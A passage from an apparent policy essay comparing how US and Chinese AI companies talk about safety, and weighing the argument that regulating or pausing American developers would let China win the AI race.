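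The last explanation is that the companies have different audiences. Li points out that US companies know the most about the risks, and that the government has to learn about them from whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers and the courts. A US developer that wants a law has to persuade Congress and the public, so it argues in the open. Chinese developers mainly have to satisfy regulators, who can ask for their data directly, so it would make sense for them to test their models and tell only officials. DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks internally without publishing the results, which is consistent with this explanation, though outsiders can't check what it tells the government.

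Z.ai's behaviour also suggests that Chinese companies say more about safety when they need foreign customers to trust them. The company has public shareholders and many foreign users, it answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and it announced its caution about GLM-5.3 on X, which China blocks.

US developers who warn of catastrophic risk probably believe what they say, though the warnings also suit the business of the companies that make them most often. Most Chinese executives avoid the subject even though the state has allowed it, so what is expected of them and whom they are addressing seem to matter more than direct orders. The political climate also makes it risky for those who do worry to say so. Chinese developers might tell their own government about a dangerous test result long before they would tell a summit, so American officials may learn more by asking Beijing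 than by inviting DeepSeek to the talks.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

American companies have often cited China as a reason not to regulate them. In March 2025, OpenAI did so over copyright and also asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing partly that complying with them could help China. The Trump administration rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026, arguing that the US could not slow down because China wasn't, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

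The companies apply the same reasoning to their own safety promises. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all said they could support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that each would do so only if several well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, however, Altman rejected the idea that OpenAI should slow down only if others did.

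The argument against a unilateral pause is strongest when it concerns safety as well as national power. Chinese developers publish less about their tests than American ones do, and they release weights they cannot recall. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones passed them, the world's most capable models might have weaker safeguards and be available to anyone. A pause could then make the world more dangerous.

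The best reply is that most proposed rules would not stop American companies. Suppose a law required six weeks of outside testing before each release. A developer could train its next model during those weeks, so each release would come six weeks later, but releases would be just as frequent. A seven-month lead over China would shrink once, to about five and a half months. China has required assessments and filings before launch for years, and its developers have kept up their pace. The Korea Times adds that American companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another, and a rule that applied to all of them would leave none at a disadvantage at home.

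Supporters of the race argument can fairly answer part of this. China's rules mostly concern content, so they show that a country can censor chatbots without falling behind, not that it can interrupt training. An outside test might also find a serious fault and cause a delay of unknown length. These are much stronger objections to the power to halt training that Amodei proposed than to incident reports or publishing test results, which take little time from research. Companies that use China as an argument against all regulation treat these very different burdens as the same.

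Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, makes a similar argument from the Chinese side. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead because he fears what China would do with the technology, so each man can cite the other as a reason to continue.
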